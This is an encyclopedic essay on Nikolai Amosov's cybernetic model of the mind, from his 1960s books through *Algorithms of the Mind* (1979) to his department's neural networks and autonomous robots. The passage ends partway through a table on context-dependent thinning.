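# Nikolai Amosov's "Algorithms of the Mind" (1979) and the model of intelligence behind it

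## Amosov's model of the mind in the 1960s

Nikolai Amosov (1913–2002) was a heart surgeon in Kiev who also developed a theory of how minds work, first in the 1960s and again in *Algorithms of the Mind* (1979). He had trained as both an engineer and a doctor. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Amosov, Nikolai* (1984) lists a college of mechanics, a medical institute and, by correspondence, the Soviet Industrial Institute. In 1960, already well known for his surgery, he founded a department of biological cybernetics at the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, according to the centenary article *Академіку Миколі Михайловичу Амосову — 100 років* (2013). He headed it until 1988, according to *Амосов Микола Михайлович* (2024), an entry in Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies, using the same concepts,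 such as feedback and information, for all three. Soviet journalists and philosophers had denounced it in the early 1950s as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Scientists rehabilitated it after Stalin's death, and in 1961 the Communist Party named it among the major tools for building communism. By then, researchers could also use the word as cover for work that the old orthodoxy had suppressed, such as genetics and any physiology outside the school of Ivan Pavlov.

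Amosov set out his theory in three books during the 1960s. The first was *Modeling of Thinking and of the Mind* (1965), which a New York publisher brought out in English as *Modeling of thinking and the mind* (1967). The second, *Моделирование сложных систем* (1968), or "Modeling of Complex Systems", is a booklet of under ninety pages for general readers. Its subjects range from the single cell to the state, and its middle chapters contain a compact account of the mind. The third was *Artificial Mind*, which the reference list of Amosov's article *Algorithm of intellect and its evolution* (1979) dates to 1969.

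### Models, programs and memory

Amosov starts from the practical complaint that disease, the upbringing of children and social relations all make people unhappy because nobody knows how to control complex systems. Engineers control a machine fully because they know it well enough to build it again, but nobody knows an organism or a psyche that well. For Amosov, knowing a thing means having a model of it in the cortex of the brain, so his theory of knowledge is also his theory of the mind.

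Amosov defines a model as a system with its own structure and activity that reflects the structure and activity of another system. A model always simplifies the original and usually distorts it. The definition is deliberately broad. A photograph is a structure that reflects a structure. An electrocardiogram on paper is a structure that reflects an activity, the heart's changing electrical potential, while the same trace on an oscilloscope screen is an activity that reflects an activity. A pattern of firing cells in the retina and a computer program are also models.

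His second basic term is "program", which means the ordered sequence of actions that takes a system from one state to another. The program lies in the system's structure, and outside influences start it. Amosov adds that one could in principle keep a complex system's program and replace the physical processes that carry it out. On this view, life is a set of programs that happen to run mainly on proteins, and an artificial system could have the same ones. If that is right, a theory of the brain can also serve as a design for a machine.

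Short-term memory is a temporary rise in the activity of some set of elements, like spots on a television screen that glow and then fade. Long-term memory is held in structure, which in the brain means the connections between nerve cells. These become easier to pass with use and harder with neglect. The brain therefore holds a scene someone is looking at in a different form from a scene they could recognise next year, and recognition consists of bringing the two together.

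### Recognition in levels

Every level combines its input in the same way. A group of elements briefly holds the incoming pattern as activity, compares it with a standard in permanent memory and, if the two match, sends out its own signal. That signal becomes part of the input to the next level up (Amosov says "storey"), which repeats the comparison. Each level therefore contains models of the models below it.

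Amosov's example has three levels. At the bottom is a row of receptors, *a* to *h*, each either active (1) or at rest (0). The second level holds models *A* to *H*, and the third holds models labeled with Greek letters. Suppose something in the outside world excites receptors *a*, *b*, *d* and *f*. Model *A* is connected to *a* and *b*, and model *B* to *d* and *f*, so both become active. Together they excite *α* on the third level, where one active element now represents a picture that took four at the bottom. The network doesn't have to search through a list, because the pattern of connections makes the comparison. Amosov notes that a machine could instead search through recoding tables stored in its memory.

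He calls models of this kind "letters", which are patterns in space taken in at one moment, and he calls sequences in time "words". For example, a single receptor might produce 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 over six ticks of a clock. Each second-level model stores three successive letters and compares them with its own standard, so one model responds to 101 and another to 110. A third-level model, *x*, responds when 101 is followed by 110. Real perception mixes letters and words, since a person watching a moving scene recognises a sequence of spatial patterns.

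Amosov also uses words to explain foresight simply. If an animal has met a sequence often enough, the first few letters excite the model of the whole word, including the part that has not happened yet. The animal can then act before the event.

So far the matching is exact, and Amosov says that such a network is only a rigid automaton with memory. In living systems the match is approximate, so any of several similar patterns on the lower level will excite the same model above. If five similar combinations on the second level all produce the same third-level letter, nobody can tell from the letter which one caused it, and information is lost (about 2.3 bits if the five are equally likely). The losses grow with each level and as the matching becomes looser.

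In return, each higher level covers more of the world. *A* stands for two receptors and *α* for four, and a model far enough up can stand for a kind of situation. Amosov also says that higher levels hold a larger number of possible models. This is true of the models one could define, but they add no information about the input. Eight on–off receptors can take only 256 patterns at any moment, so the levels above them can distinguish at most 256. The levels do reduce the amount of memory needed. A memory that kept every detail of every scene would be unimaginably large, and Amosov concludes that layered, approximate processing is the only possible way to know a complex system.

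Amosov makes two additions that partly compensate for what the models of meaning leave out. The first is a parallel set of models of "qualities", chiefly the strength of a stimulus and the speed of its change. In speech, for example, the same sentence means different things at a different pitch, pace or volume. The second is to keep the low-level picture along with the high-level meaning, since a mind that has both knows more about an object than a mind that has only one. Meaning still remains subjective. The standards differ between individuals and shift with the individual's state, so two people can extract quite different systems of meaning from the same input.

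### Feelings and attention

Approximate matching on many levels produces far too many matches. Amosov illustrates this with the nonsense string "ablumgonuviro". On the second level, separate models match "ab", "lumgo" and "nu". On the third, models match "ablumgo" and "nuviro", and on the fourth, a model matches the whole string. Models of parts, wholes and qualities are all active at once, and they call for different responses.

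Models compete, and strong ones inhibit weak ones, leaving fewer active. A model's strength can come from past training or from feelings. Amosov treats feelings as models too, ones that reflect the body's needs. The body excites them from below (hunger), and models of outside events excite them from above (fear, anger). An active feeling makes the models related to it more excitable. An animal therefore sees everything in front of it but recognises mainly what worries or interests it. Because matching is loose, it sometimes mistakes something similar for the thing it wants or fears.

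Feelings bias action in the same way. A recognised image is linked to several models of action, and the feeling active at the time makes one of them easier to activate than the others. A model at the top level then excites simpler movements at the levels below, either all together or in a set order, while inhibition prevents a switch to another action before this one is finished. Receptors in the muscles send signals back, and the brain compares them with the sequence it expected.

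Humans have many feelings that do not originate in the body. Upbringing trains models and actions that society needs, such as those of duty and conscience. With long enough training, these acquire their own feelings, which can inhibit the innate ones. Amosov thinks these acquired feelings can even make bodily processes work against their biological purpose. He attributes this to the human cortex, whose cells learn easily and stay highly active after use, allowing it to override instincts as well as help satisfy them.

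For animals with a cortex, Amosov adds a separate mechanism, the amplification–inhibition system, or SUT from its Russian initials. At each moment the SUT strengthens the model that is already most excited and inhibits the rest. He imagines it as a central station with a branching network, closely tied to the feelings, which supply it with "nervous energy". His example is an animal facing a wolf, a sheep and a river. Each has its own model and its own response, but the animal can do only one thing at a time. Amosov infers the SUT from the need for it, without identifying a brain structure that does this job, because with so many models active, purposeful behaviour would be impossible unless something imposed an order.

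Amosov calls this selection attention and describes it as the first stage of consciousness. He regards consciousness as a program, a particular way of processing information, so it can exist in part. Animals with a cortex have the first part, which singles out whatever matters most at the moment. Humans can also tell a real event from an imagined one, and the present from a memory or a guess about the future, and they hold models of themselves ("I") and of other people ("not-I").

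The subconscious is then the processing in the models that the SUT is currently inhibiting, so it needs no separate place in the brain. Those models are still weakly active and still gather information about secondary events inside and outside the body, and if one of them becomes important enough, it takes over. The same thought can therefore be conscious at one moment and subconscious the next without moving. The account does not explain why the strengthened model should come with any experience, and Amosov does not raise the question in the booklet.

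### How a person chooses

Human choice draws on all of this machinery. Amosov describes it roughly as follows.

1. A person recognises an event, and the model of the event arouses several feelings at once. Some belong to instincts and others, such as duty, to upbringing.
2. Each feeling may favour a different action. The person tries the actions out in imagination, one after another, with real movement switched off.
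3. Each imagined action excites a centre of the pleasant and a centre of the unpleasant to some degree, and memory keeps the result.
4. The person also holds models of other people, usually close ones, complete with models of their feelings. Their imagined pleasure or distress pleases or distresses the person who is choosing, and this counts as well.
5. The person compares the stored results and carries out the action with the most pleasant and least unpleasant total, correcting it along the way through the same channels.

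Suppose a doctor at home gets a call from a colleague who is too ill to finish a night shift. The doctor can refuse, take the whole shift or take half of it, and is thinking of two other people, the colleague and a spouse. The scores in the table are invented, and Amosov gives none. In each cell, the first number is the score for the pleasant feeling the doctor expects to have because of that person, and the second is the score for the unpleasant feeling.

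| Action | "I" | Colleague | Spouse | Pleasant total | Unpleasant total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 6, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 0 | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| Take the whole shift | 3, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 4 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Take half the shift | 4, 3 | 3, 1 | 1, 1 | 8 | 5 | +3 |

Counting only the doctor's own feelings, refusing scores +3, against +1 and −2 for the other options. When the doctor's feelings on behalf of the other two people are added, taking half the shift scores highest. The calculation has no separate moral faculty, so other people affect the choice only as far as the doctor has learned to feel something on their behalf. Amosov accepts this. He says that what people do depends on how strained their instincts are and how well upbringing has trained their ethics.

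The table also shows that the rule "most pleasant and least unpleasant" does not always pick out a single action. Refusing has the highest pleasant total, but half a shift has the lowest unpleasant total. Amosov does not specify how to trade the two off, though subtracting the unpleasant total from the pleasant one is the obvious way. He also does not say how much each person's feelings count. If the colleague's feelings counted for half as much, the doctor would refuse, by a score of +4 to +2.

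Amosov knew he lacked numbers. In the same booklet, he writes that physiology and psychology had accumulated facts and theories, but nearly all of them were qualitative and many contradicted one another. He proposed to proceed anyway by what he called heuristic modelling, which meant taking a specialist's hypothesis, guessing the missing quantities, running the model on a computer and correcting it wherever its behaviour differed from the original's. He called such a model a modern form of hypothesis, and his theory of the mind is best read as one. He preferred to build models as networks of neuron-like elements, and thought programs made of algorithmic blocks were suited to narrower tasks such as diagnosis or machine translation.

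### The reception of the 1965 book

The fullest account of how Soviet scientists received the theory is *The “Bible” of the Biocybernetics Department*, a history from Amosov's own department. It describes the reaction to *Modeling of Thinking and of the Mind* as "weakly aggressive". It is an insider's summary that quotes no reviews and names no opponents, but it gives specific reasons for the reaction.

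The physiologist Bernstein started a long dispute in the journal *Voprosy filosofii* over whether Pavlov's theory of higher nervous activity still held, and the traditional side lost much of it. The dispute made previously unacceptable ideas permissible and weakened the doctrine that the higher functions of the brain cannot be reduced to the lower ones. Amosov's 1968 booklet still uses Pavlov's vocabulary of conditioned reflexes and signal systems, but it puts them inside a scheme of programs and levels that Pavlov's followers would have attacked some years earlier.

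Psychologists had meanwhile adopted many ideas from cybernetics, and some openly treated mental processes as information processing. The official doctrines in their field had weakened but not disappeared, and bookshops still shelved psychology under "The Theory of Marxism-Leninism". According to the department's history, the authorities would certainly have rejected the book five or ten years earlier, but they did not reject it in 1965, and the department's work went on without interference. Amosov's seat in the Supreme Soviet, the national legislature, apparently helped because it signaled that his theories were ideologically acceptable.

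The book was a "bible" in the sense that successive generations of researchers in Amosov's department worked from its plan for a couple of decades. Amosov had proposed to simulate the whole brain of a human being as a social creature, rather than memory, perception or learning separately. The department's historians trace its later turn to robots back to this plan.

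## Intelligence as an algorithm: the 1979 restatement

*Algorithms of the Mind* came out in 1979 from Naukova Dumka, the Kiev publisher of Amosov's 1960s books. Amosov's own bibliography gives that date, while the Encyclopedia of Ukraine dates his study of algorithms of the mind to 1975, probably by mistake. He also published an eight-page article, "Algorithm of intellect and its evolution", in the March–April 1979 issue of the journal *Kibernetika*. The article's four references are all to earlier work by Amosov and his department, from the 1965 book to *Automata and Intelligent Behavior* (1973), which he wrote with three colleagues.

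Nothing in that list suggests that *Algorithms of the Mind* was a new start. The department's history, *The “Bible” of the Biocybernetics Department*, also counts it among several books, including *Human Nature* (1983), that developed the ideas of 1965. Amosov later dated the main hypothesis about the algorithm to the early 1960s.

Amosov's fullest statement of the algorithm is in *Энциклопедия Амосова* ("Amosov's Encyclopedia", 2002), a collection of his popular writings that he cut, edited and supplemented near the end of his life. Some details of the algorithm in that edition may therefore date from after 1979.

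### The steps of the algorithm

The Russian word *razum* covers mind, reason and intellect. Amosov defines it as an apparatus that controls objects by acting on models of them, according to criteria. Acting on a model means raising its activity. A criterion is a measurable quality of the object that the mind compares with its own needs. The General Algorithm of Mind is the order in which any mind activates its models to control something.

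Amosov distinguishes two kinds of mind, both of which use the algorithm. One is an instrument, an improved regulator that works for whoever sets the task, and he prefers the word "intellect" for it. The other is a personality, which has programs for survival and self-assertion and works for itself.

A mind works in portions, which Amosov calls functional acts. His example is a person who meets a dog.

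1. The person glimpses an animal from the corner of an eye and turns to look at it (tuning).
2. The eyes convert the light into nerve impulses, and a temporary model of the animal forms in short-term memory (perception).
3. The brain lays this model over the models in permanent memory and activates the most similar one, which brings its links with it (recognition). The animal is a large dog, and probably a vicious one.
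4. Those links bring up possible futures, and the mind takes two of them further (forecasting). The dog is running this way, but it is still far off and could turn aside. The person concludes that it will keep coming.
5. The forecast excites feelings, and these supply a first motive (evaluation). Fear favours running away. The alternative is to scare the dog by shouting.
6. The person checks what the body can do (possibilities), and there is enough strength to run.
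7. The person forms a model of the desired result, such as reaching a particular hiding place (goal-setting). From here on, the distance to the goal governs the motive to go from one stage to the next.
8. The person divides the route into sections and draws up four matching plans, for the intermediate goals, the actions, the effort and the feelings (planning).
9. The person makes a final choice between the alternatives (decision). The activity of the chosen plan rises sharply, because it now has to drive muscles.
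10. The person runs, glancing at the dog and at the road ahead, and corrects the movement wherever it departs from the plan (execution).
11. The person compares the result with the need and the effort, and remembers the episode (ending). The dog has stopped, so perhaps the run was unnecessary.

In Amosov's model, a person goes through the eleven stages of an act in repeated circles, so someone chased by a dog can act without working through each stage carefully. The first circle is a rough estimate, with vague perception, uncertain recognition and an approximate balance of benefits against difficulties. If the balance is strongly positive, the person acts at once and settles the details on the way. If it is clearly negative, the person abandons the act, which remains for a while as a thought. If the action looks promising but too uncertain, the person starts a second circle from the beginning,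 looking more closely and considering more candidate models. Greater precision takes time and energy but lowers the risk of failure, and how long a person keeps checking depends on how willing they are to take risks.

Amosov shows how a computer that advises doctors could follow the same pattern. The program uses the patient's complaint to list the few most likely illnesses and immediately rates how dangerous and treatable each one is. Those ratings determine how certain the diagnosis must be before treatment starts. A cold therefore wouldn't require an examination of every organ, while a suspected heart attack would justify much more testing.

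An act can also start from a memory, with the early stages running in imagination while a "centre of reality" is off. If the action promises success, the person looks for an opportunity to do it. Most acts in living minds stop at recognition, evaluation or planning and never reach the muscles. Amosov thinks ordinary spontaneous thought consists mainly of these unfinished acts. Finishing one often takes extra energy, which he attributes to Pavlov's "goal reflex", a drive to complete what one has begun, and in humans also to the conviction "I must".

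### From the cell to the machine

The "evolution" in Amosov's account runs through every system that controls itself using models. A cell already has the simplest mind, and its genome is a model made of molecules. Animals have models made of neurons, use nerve impulses as signals, and go through the same functional act as humans, but without words. Humans add speech, creativity and a consciousness that can follow its own thoughts. In society, the models and signals are made of words. The next stage will have electronic models.

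Much of this sequence was already in Amosov's 1968 booklet, which describes every complex system as having one part that receives input from the outside world, one that acts on that world, and an inner part that carries the system's own needs. In a single-celled organism, these functions rest on three levels of chemistry: working reactions at the bottom, RNA above them as a probable short-term memory, and DNA at the top as long-term memory. The booklet's diagram shows the parts of a system, and the later algorithm adds the order in which they work.

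Society is the hardest case because it has no fixed network of neurons. Amosov treats it as a network of individual minds that exchange speech, writing and objects. A sole ruler controls other people almost like his or her own hands. In a democracy, each member of the governing group has a model of the society and of the other members, and the group needs a procedure for reaching agreement. Amosov argues that a collective can never be as rational as its cleverest members, because those members have to simplify their models for everyone else. But he considers the collective mind more effective overall than the individual mind, and cites civilisation as proof.

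The algorithm specifies less as it is applied to more kinds of system. Amosov allows it to shrink to a simple reflex, which has no goal-setting or comparison of plans. A cell, a dog and a parliament share at most the steps of taking something in, comparing it with a stored model and responding. The eleven stages describe a human being and, with less confidence, an animal.

### What changed after the 1960s

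The table compares the 1968 booklet with the restatement of 2002.

| Element | 1968 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A simplified and usually distorted reflection of another system | The same | None |
| Program | The order of changes in any system | A general algorithm, with particular programs under it | New name for the general case |
| Functional act | A phrase in the definition of "program" | A unit of thought and action with eleven stages | Much more detail |
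| Feelings | Models of bodily needs and social demands | Criteria and needs, with feeling as the measure of a need | Wider, to include machines and states |
| "Letter" and "word" | A pattern in space and a sequence in time | An element of a code and a model made of such elements | New meanings |
| Amplification–inhibition system (SUT) | A central station with a branching network | Competition between models, with no centre | New mechanism |
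| Basis of choice | The most pleasant and least unpleasant total | A single "level of emotional comfort" | One scale |

Several of the stages predate 1979. In *Intelligent Behaviour Systems Based on Semantic Networks* (1973), Amosov, Kasatkin and colleagues proposed models of planning, decision-making, concept formation and the evaluation of situations. In a semantic network, nodes stand for concepts and links stand for the relations between them. Amosov and his colleagues still called the mind's main procedures "programs".

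The largest change concerns attention. By 2002 Amosov had concluded that the SUT's central station could not work in a brain, because it would have to poll millions of models at every moment. It had worked in his department's programs only because they had few models.

He replaced it with two kinds of inhibition. An active model inhibits its neighbours and so becomes more dominant, until it is the only strongly active model left and becomes the conscious thought. Its own activity then triggers a second kind of inhibition, which weakens it and lets another model take over. Before it fades, it sends activity along its strongest link, which gives a related model an advantage in becoming the next thought. This is how Amosov explains the continuity of thought. The revision removes a part he had postulated only because the theory needed it, and uses processes that physiologists already recognised.

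The change in how a mind chooses is smaller, but it gives the model a scale it lacked for comparing any two possible actions. This scale, the "level of emotional comfort", adds up the pleasant and unpleasant parts of every feeling. Amosov also tried to find some of the missing weights. In June 1990 he ran a questionnaire in the newspaper *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, received more than 5,000 replies and selected 500 from people he counted as experts, such as psychologists, doctors and teachers. Among other things, he concluded that upbringing can change innate needs by about 25% and that egoism is twenty times as strong as altruism.

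That second number would change the decision of the doctor whose sick colleague needs a replacement for the night. When everyone's feelings counted equally, taking half the shift scored highest, at +3. If the feelings about the colleague and the spouse count one-twentieth as much as the doctor's own, refusing scores 2.95 and taking half the shift only 1.1. This is a crude use of an average, since people care more about a spouse than about a stranger, and Amosov said he did not overrate his questionnaires. Still, the example shows how much of the theory's content depends on numbers it does not include.

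### What "algorithm" adds to "program"

In the 1968 sense of the word, both a knee jerk and a day's work in a factory had a "program". "Algorithm" implies the stronger claim that all minds share a single sequence of operations on models. If the claim is true, an engineer who builds that sequence has built a mind. A psychologist could refute it by finding a mind that lacks the sequence.

In mathematics, however, an algorithm is a finite list of instructions exact enough for anyone to carry out in the same way. Amosov's stages are not this exact. "Activate the most similar model", for example, requires a measure of similarity. An animal at dusk might have the outline of a dog and the gait of a wolf, and which stored model is more similar depends on how outline and gait are weighted, which he doesn't specify. He considered the rules by which a mind generalises very hard to formalise. His example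 is a person who walks down a street and remembers one bright sign and one handsome figure, but retains the rest of the way only as a general model of walking.

The order of the stages is loose too. In a shorter list in the same 2002 book, evaluation comes before forecasting. Acts may also break off, return to an earlier stage, or run along two tracks at once, one of images and one of words. His scheme is closer to a specification of what a thinking program would have to do than to an algorithm that a programmer could code directly.

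This looseness makes the theory hard to falsify. Its central principle is that all mental activity works to reduce the unpleasant and increase the pleasant. If a prisoner under torture refuses to name a friend, the theory's explanation is that a trained conviction was stronger than the pain. If the prisoner gives the name, the explanation is that the pain was stronger. Both outcomes fit the theory because nobody measured the two feelings before the choice.

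Some of Amosov's narrower claims are easier to test. He says that nobody can hold a thought for more than a few seconds before another displaces it, and that silent verbal thought always sends faint impulses to the larynx and tongue. Experimenters could find exceptions to either claim, but the algorithm doesn't depend on them being true. His model of personality is a better test. In its simplest form, it is a system of four equations that relate work to pay, work to fatigue, and pay to feeling. Solving them predicts how much work a person will do, how much they will earn and how content they will be. Researchers could test these predictions if they first fixed the curves from separate measurements.

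Amosov's best reply to such doubts is that a hypothesis about a complex system should be tested by building a working model. A model has to run, and its builders have to state every element and connection, whereas descriptions of minds and societies can contradict each other for decades. His department meant its networks to be such models. As an experiment with no practical use, he also proposed building an artificial mind with very few models that would still have imagination, simple creativity and the ability to take another person's point of view. He admitted that it would be a very limited creature, able to live only in an extremely simplified world. Other scientists did not share his interest in it.

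The reply works as an argument for sufficiency, because if such a creature behaved as Amosov expected, his mechanisms would be enough to produce that behaviour. Human brains might still produce it by other means, so evidence about the brain would have to come from physiology. Amosov wrote in 2002 that nobody had yet isolated the groups of neurons his models represent. He was also willing to give up a model that did not work. About twenty years earlier, he had tried to put numbers into his diagram of society, but he stopped when he decided that every box in it was a self-organising system that kept changing.

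### Why machines should surpass people

Amosov's expectation that machines will overtake humans follows from his theory. Intelligence consists of operations on models, and those operations do not depend on nerve tissue, as he had argued in 1968. A brain can hold only a limited number of models, and a machine can hold more. The 1968 booklet had already proposed artificial modelling devices to extend what people can know.

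By 2002 Amosov had a further reason, the three defects he saw in every natural mind. It is limited, because its models are simpler than the world. It is subjective, because the strongest feeling of the moment distorts its judgement. It gets carried away, because activating a model makes it easier to activate again, so an idea can reinforce itself. A machine built for a restricted purpose could reduce all three defects, and Amosov thought that within such limits it would be more rational than a person.

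Amosov made the boldest version of this prediction earlier, in *Modeling of intelligence* (1974). He expected researchers to develop models "isomorphic to the algorithmic structure of human intelligence" in the near future, meaning that the parts and relations of the model would correspond one to one with those of that structure. He expected these models to ultimately surpass human intelligence, and thought an artificial intelligence could greatly accelerate science. The prediction requires the machine to follow the same general sequence of operations as human intelligence, but not to copy any particular person. Amosov later called such a copy impossible in principle because a mind keeps reorganising itself.

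The third step is the weakest. More models help only if the machine can find the relevant one and weigh it against the others, and each additional model makes that work harder. Amosov came to see this as the main obstacle. In 2002 he listed fourteen mechanisms of the human mind, from changing priorities among many criteria to fantasy, and judged that programmers could write any one of them separately but had no hope yet of combining them all. He concluded that a universal artificial mind comparable to the natural one was impossible for the foreseeable future. What impressed him most was the figure of 100 billion neurons, each with a thousand or more connections. (He assigned them to the cortex, though the number is closer to that of the whole brain.)

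Amosov soon became more optimistic, after hearing that a program on the internet was answering thousands of queries at once from the thirty volumes of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia. He wrote that an effort on the scale of the genome project might reproduce a considerable part of the human mind's abilities. Elsewhere in the book he says that human-level artificial intelligence will undoubtedly come, but that it won't copy biological structures, because the speed of electronics can make up for the brain's complexity.

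The prediction that machines will surpass people therefore does not depend on any of the designs Amosov considered. In 1974, he preferred to reproduce the structure of human intelligence. In 2002, he expected a mixture, with neural networks recognising patterns at the lower levels and digital programs handling abstract concepts at the higher ones. He thought a powerful mind made wholly of neuron-like elements would need something like a brain stem, with built-in reflexes and criteria, and that people would then have to teach it and bring it up like a child. He called that idea fantasy.

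In October 2026, Anthropic reported in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" that an internal Claude model, with no human input, had found the core of a method for solving 3-SAT, a logic problem, faster than was possible under a widely used hypothesis. Anthropic did not build Claude on Amosov's scheme of feelings, functional acts and an amplification–inhibition system, so the result supports his prediction in one field of science but not his proposed route to it.

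Amosov says little about danger. He wrote in 2002 that the road to a creative artificial mind would be very long and that its results for "human" civilisation were quite unclear. He asked whether the prospect of combining eugenics with artificial intelligence was tempting or frightening, but did not answer. He doubted that people could soon entrust a patient, a child's upbringing or a state to a machine, mainly because all three are too complex and keep changing themselves. For the time being, he wanted machines to be advisers, with an operator who could stop the program and add conditions. He thought machines might later take over many government functions and instil beliefs that would soften people's natural egoism.

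## From the theory to networks and robots

Amosov thought the way to test a hypothesis about the mind was to build a working model of it. His department was already doing this in the early 1970s, first with networks simulated on computers and then with robots that drove around a park in Kiev.

### One node for each concept

The department's basic design was the M-network. Each node in it stands for a whole concept, feeling or action, such as "wolf", "fear" or "run away". A node's activity is a number. Links carry activity from one node to another, and each link's weight sets how much gets through. In Amosov's picture of the brain, each model is a pattern of many nerve cells, so an M-network leaves out the lower levels and starts with whole concepts.

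Suppose an animal sees a wolf far off and a sheep nearby. This example uses an invented rule and numbers to keep the arithmetic short, but its steps follow Amosov's theory. A node's activity is its input from the senses or the body, *sᵢ*, plus the activity of each node linked to it, multiplied by the weight of the link: *xᵢ = sᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ*, where *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of the link from node *j* to node *i*.

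1. The senses set "wolf" to 0.4 and "sheep" to 0.6. The body sets "hunger" to 0.2.
2. A link of weight 2 runs from "wolf" to "fear", which rises to 0.8.
3. Each feeling sends activity back to the concept it concerns, along a link of weight 0.5. "Wolf" rises by 0.4 to 0.8, and "sheep" rises by 0.1 to 0.7.
4. The amplification–inhibition system (SUT) finds the more active concept, "wolf", adds 0.2 to it and takes 0.2 from the other. "Wolf" is now at 1.0 and "sheep" at 0.5.
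5. Links of weight 1 pass these values on to "run away" and "chase". If an action needs at least 0.8 to start, the animal runs away.

The sheep made a stronger impression on the senses than the wolf, but fear reversed that order. With "hunger" at 0.8, "sheep" would reach 1.0 in the third step, the SUT would favour it, and the same network would chase the sheep despite the wolf.

The engineers also took an early interest in the SUT. Amosov and Ernst Kussul, a researcher in his department, published a paper on its possible structure in 1969. Rachkovskij and Kussul (2000) cite it in *Building large-scale hierarchical models of the world with binary sparse distributed representations*. In their 1973 paper on semantic networks, Amosov and colleagues described their models of planning and decision-making, along with some experiments. Amosov later judged that a central SUT worked in the department's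 programs only because they contained few models.

Rachkovskij and Kussul came to a similar conclusion about local codes, which give each item its own node. Such codes are easy to read, can be built by hand, and can be simulated on toy tasks with little computation. But a model of the real world needs far more items than anyone can wire up.

### TAIR and the robots that followed

Kussul started and led the robot work, and he later succeeded Amosov as head of the department. According to *The “Bible” of the Biocybernetics Department*, the robots grew out of research aimed at practical results. Amosov at first strongly objected to this digression into hardware, and his colleagues had to reassure him. The history doesn't give his reasons, but he had set out to model a human being as a social creature, and very little of that theory is needed to make a cart avoid trees.

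The first machine was TAIR, the Transport Automatic Integral Robot, which the department built between 1972 and 1975. According to the department's history, it was the first autonomous transport robot in the USSR. It was a powered three-wheeled barrow with a rangefinder and touch sensors. Its neural network was a physical circuit, with a small transistor circuit for each node and a resistor for each link. A resistor's value can serve as the link's weight because it determines how much current passes through.

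The department had its rooms in Amosov's heart clinic and tested TAIR in the park beside it. The researchers gave the robot the coordinates of a destination, which it had to reach without hitting people, trees or benches. They presented the results at an international conference on artificial intelligence in Tbilisi in 1975 and showed a short film of the robot. Their conference paper, *Transport Robot with Network Control System* (Amosov, Kussul and Fomenko, 1975), describes the network's inputs and general structure and sets out a plan for refining it. Amosov had a second paper there, *Active Semantic Networks in Robots with Independent Control* (1975), written with Kasatkin and Kasatkina.

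TAIR showed that a network built in hardware could steer a vehicle outdoors without a driver. The department's history does not give the number of runs or collisions or compare TAIR with an ordinary controller, so the test does not show that a network steered better than other methods would have. The test also provides little evidence about Amosov's account of feelings, conscience or imagination, because steering around a bench requires none of them.

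The researchers learned from TAIR that organising a robot's interaction with a natural environment was harder than they had expected, and that the network had to be trainable. The circuit used fixed resistors, so changing how the robot responded meant replacing parts.

In 1979 the department built MALYSH ("little one") to study whether neural networks could control robots that learn. In 1980–81 it built STAR, a small prototype on which the researchers worked out control algorithms for a large transport robot based on a commercial truck loader.

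In *Description of a moving robot as a neuron-like network*, Gol'tsev and Kussul (1982) reported experiments with a laboratory robot. They submitted the paper in January 1981, so the robot may have been MALYSH or STAR. The operator specified the destination, the navigation system kept updating the robot's coordinates, and a neuron-like network steered it among obstacles. In Amosov's terms, such a robot is an instrument rather than a personality because its goal comes from outside.

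The Soviet Ministry of Defence ordered the last robot, MAVR (1984–86), which was meant to be an autonomous vehicle that could cross complex, uneven ground. Its barrel-shaped wheels held and protected the control circuits. Rangefinders, optical sensors and touch sensors sent data to a neural network in an on-board computer. A decision block then chose the direction or some other action, and actuators carried it out. The history describes MAVR as highly manoeuvrable but does not record whether the ministry ever used the design.

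In the 1980s the party and the government issued direct instructions making robotics a priority, and many Soviet artificial intelligence researchers found a place in the field. But the country's industry could not use such advanced devices effectively, and the robotics boom faded. The department's robot period ended with MAVR.

Amosov, Kussul and five colleagues summed up the decade in *Neurocomputers and Intelligent Robots* (1991). Besides robots, the book covered the department's work on expert systems, programs that give advice using specialists' knowledge. Much of that knowledge consists of vague estimates, such as a doctor's sense that one symptom makes an illness somewhat more likely. This work produced VESTA, a program that helped experts express their knowledge as a neural network, which could then automatically become a decision-support system.

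VESTA is closer than any of the robots to the heuristic modelling that Amosov proposed in 1968, which also started from a specialist's beliefs. VESTA also suited his later view that machines should act as advisers for now. The department's history doesn't report how good VESTA's advice was.

### From single nodes to patterns

By the early 1990s Kussul, Dmitri Rachkovskij and Tatiana Baidyk were working on a different kind of network, the associative-projective neural network. They kept Amosov's aim of a layered model of the world but changed how items are represented. Each item is a pattern of active units spread over a large set, rather than a single node of its own, and any one unit can belong to the patterns of many items. The patterns are binary (each unit is either on or off) and sparse (only a small share of the units is on).

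The first gain is capacity. If each item uses ten of 1,000 units and no two items share a unit, there is room for 100 items. Allowing items to share units gives about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten. Far fewer are usable in practice, because patterns that overlap heavily are hard to tell apart, but the number is still vastly greater than 100.

The second gain is that patterns can represent similarity. In an M-network, "dog" and "wolf" are two nodes, and nothing about the nodes indicates that the animals are alike. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021) criticize local codes in general for this in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*. With patterns, similar items can share units, and a program can measure their similarity by counting the shared ones. This partly supplies the similarity measure that Amosov's algorithm lacks, although a person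 or a learning process still has to decide how many units each feature gets.

Patterns also brought a problem, known as the superposition catastrophe. If a wolf is beside a river and a sheep is farther along the same river, the network activates the patterns for "wolf" and "river", then those for "river" and "sheep". When all these patterns are active together, the result is the same as for a wolf beside a sheep with the river somewhere else. A local code has the same problem. It can avoid it by adding a new node for every combination, but the number of combinations grows much too fast.

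The remedy in associative-projective networks is Context-Dependent Thinning, which Rachkovskij (1999) describes as a procedure that binds patterns together and keeps the result sparse. The network first switches on all the units of the items being combined. It then switches most of them off, and whether a unit stays on depends on which other units are on.

A toy version with nine units in a circle shows how this works. A unit stays on only if the unit just before it is also on (unit 9 comes before unit 1). A real network would use thousands of units, linked in a scrambled order instead of neighbour to neighbour.

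| Item or pair | Units on before thinning | Units on after thinning |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 1, 3, 8 | |
| River | 2, 4, 6 | |
| Sheep | 5, 7, 9 | |
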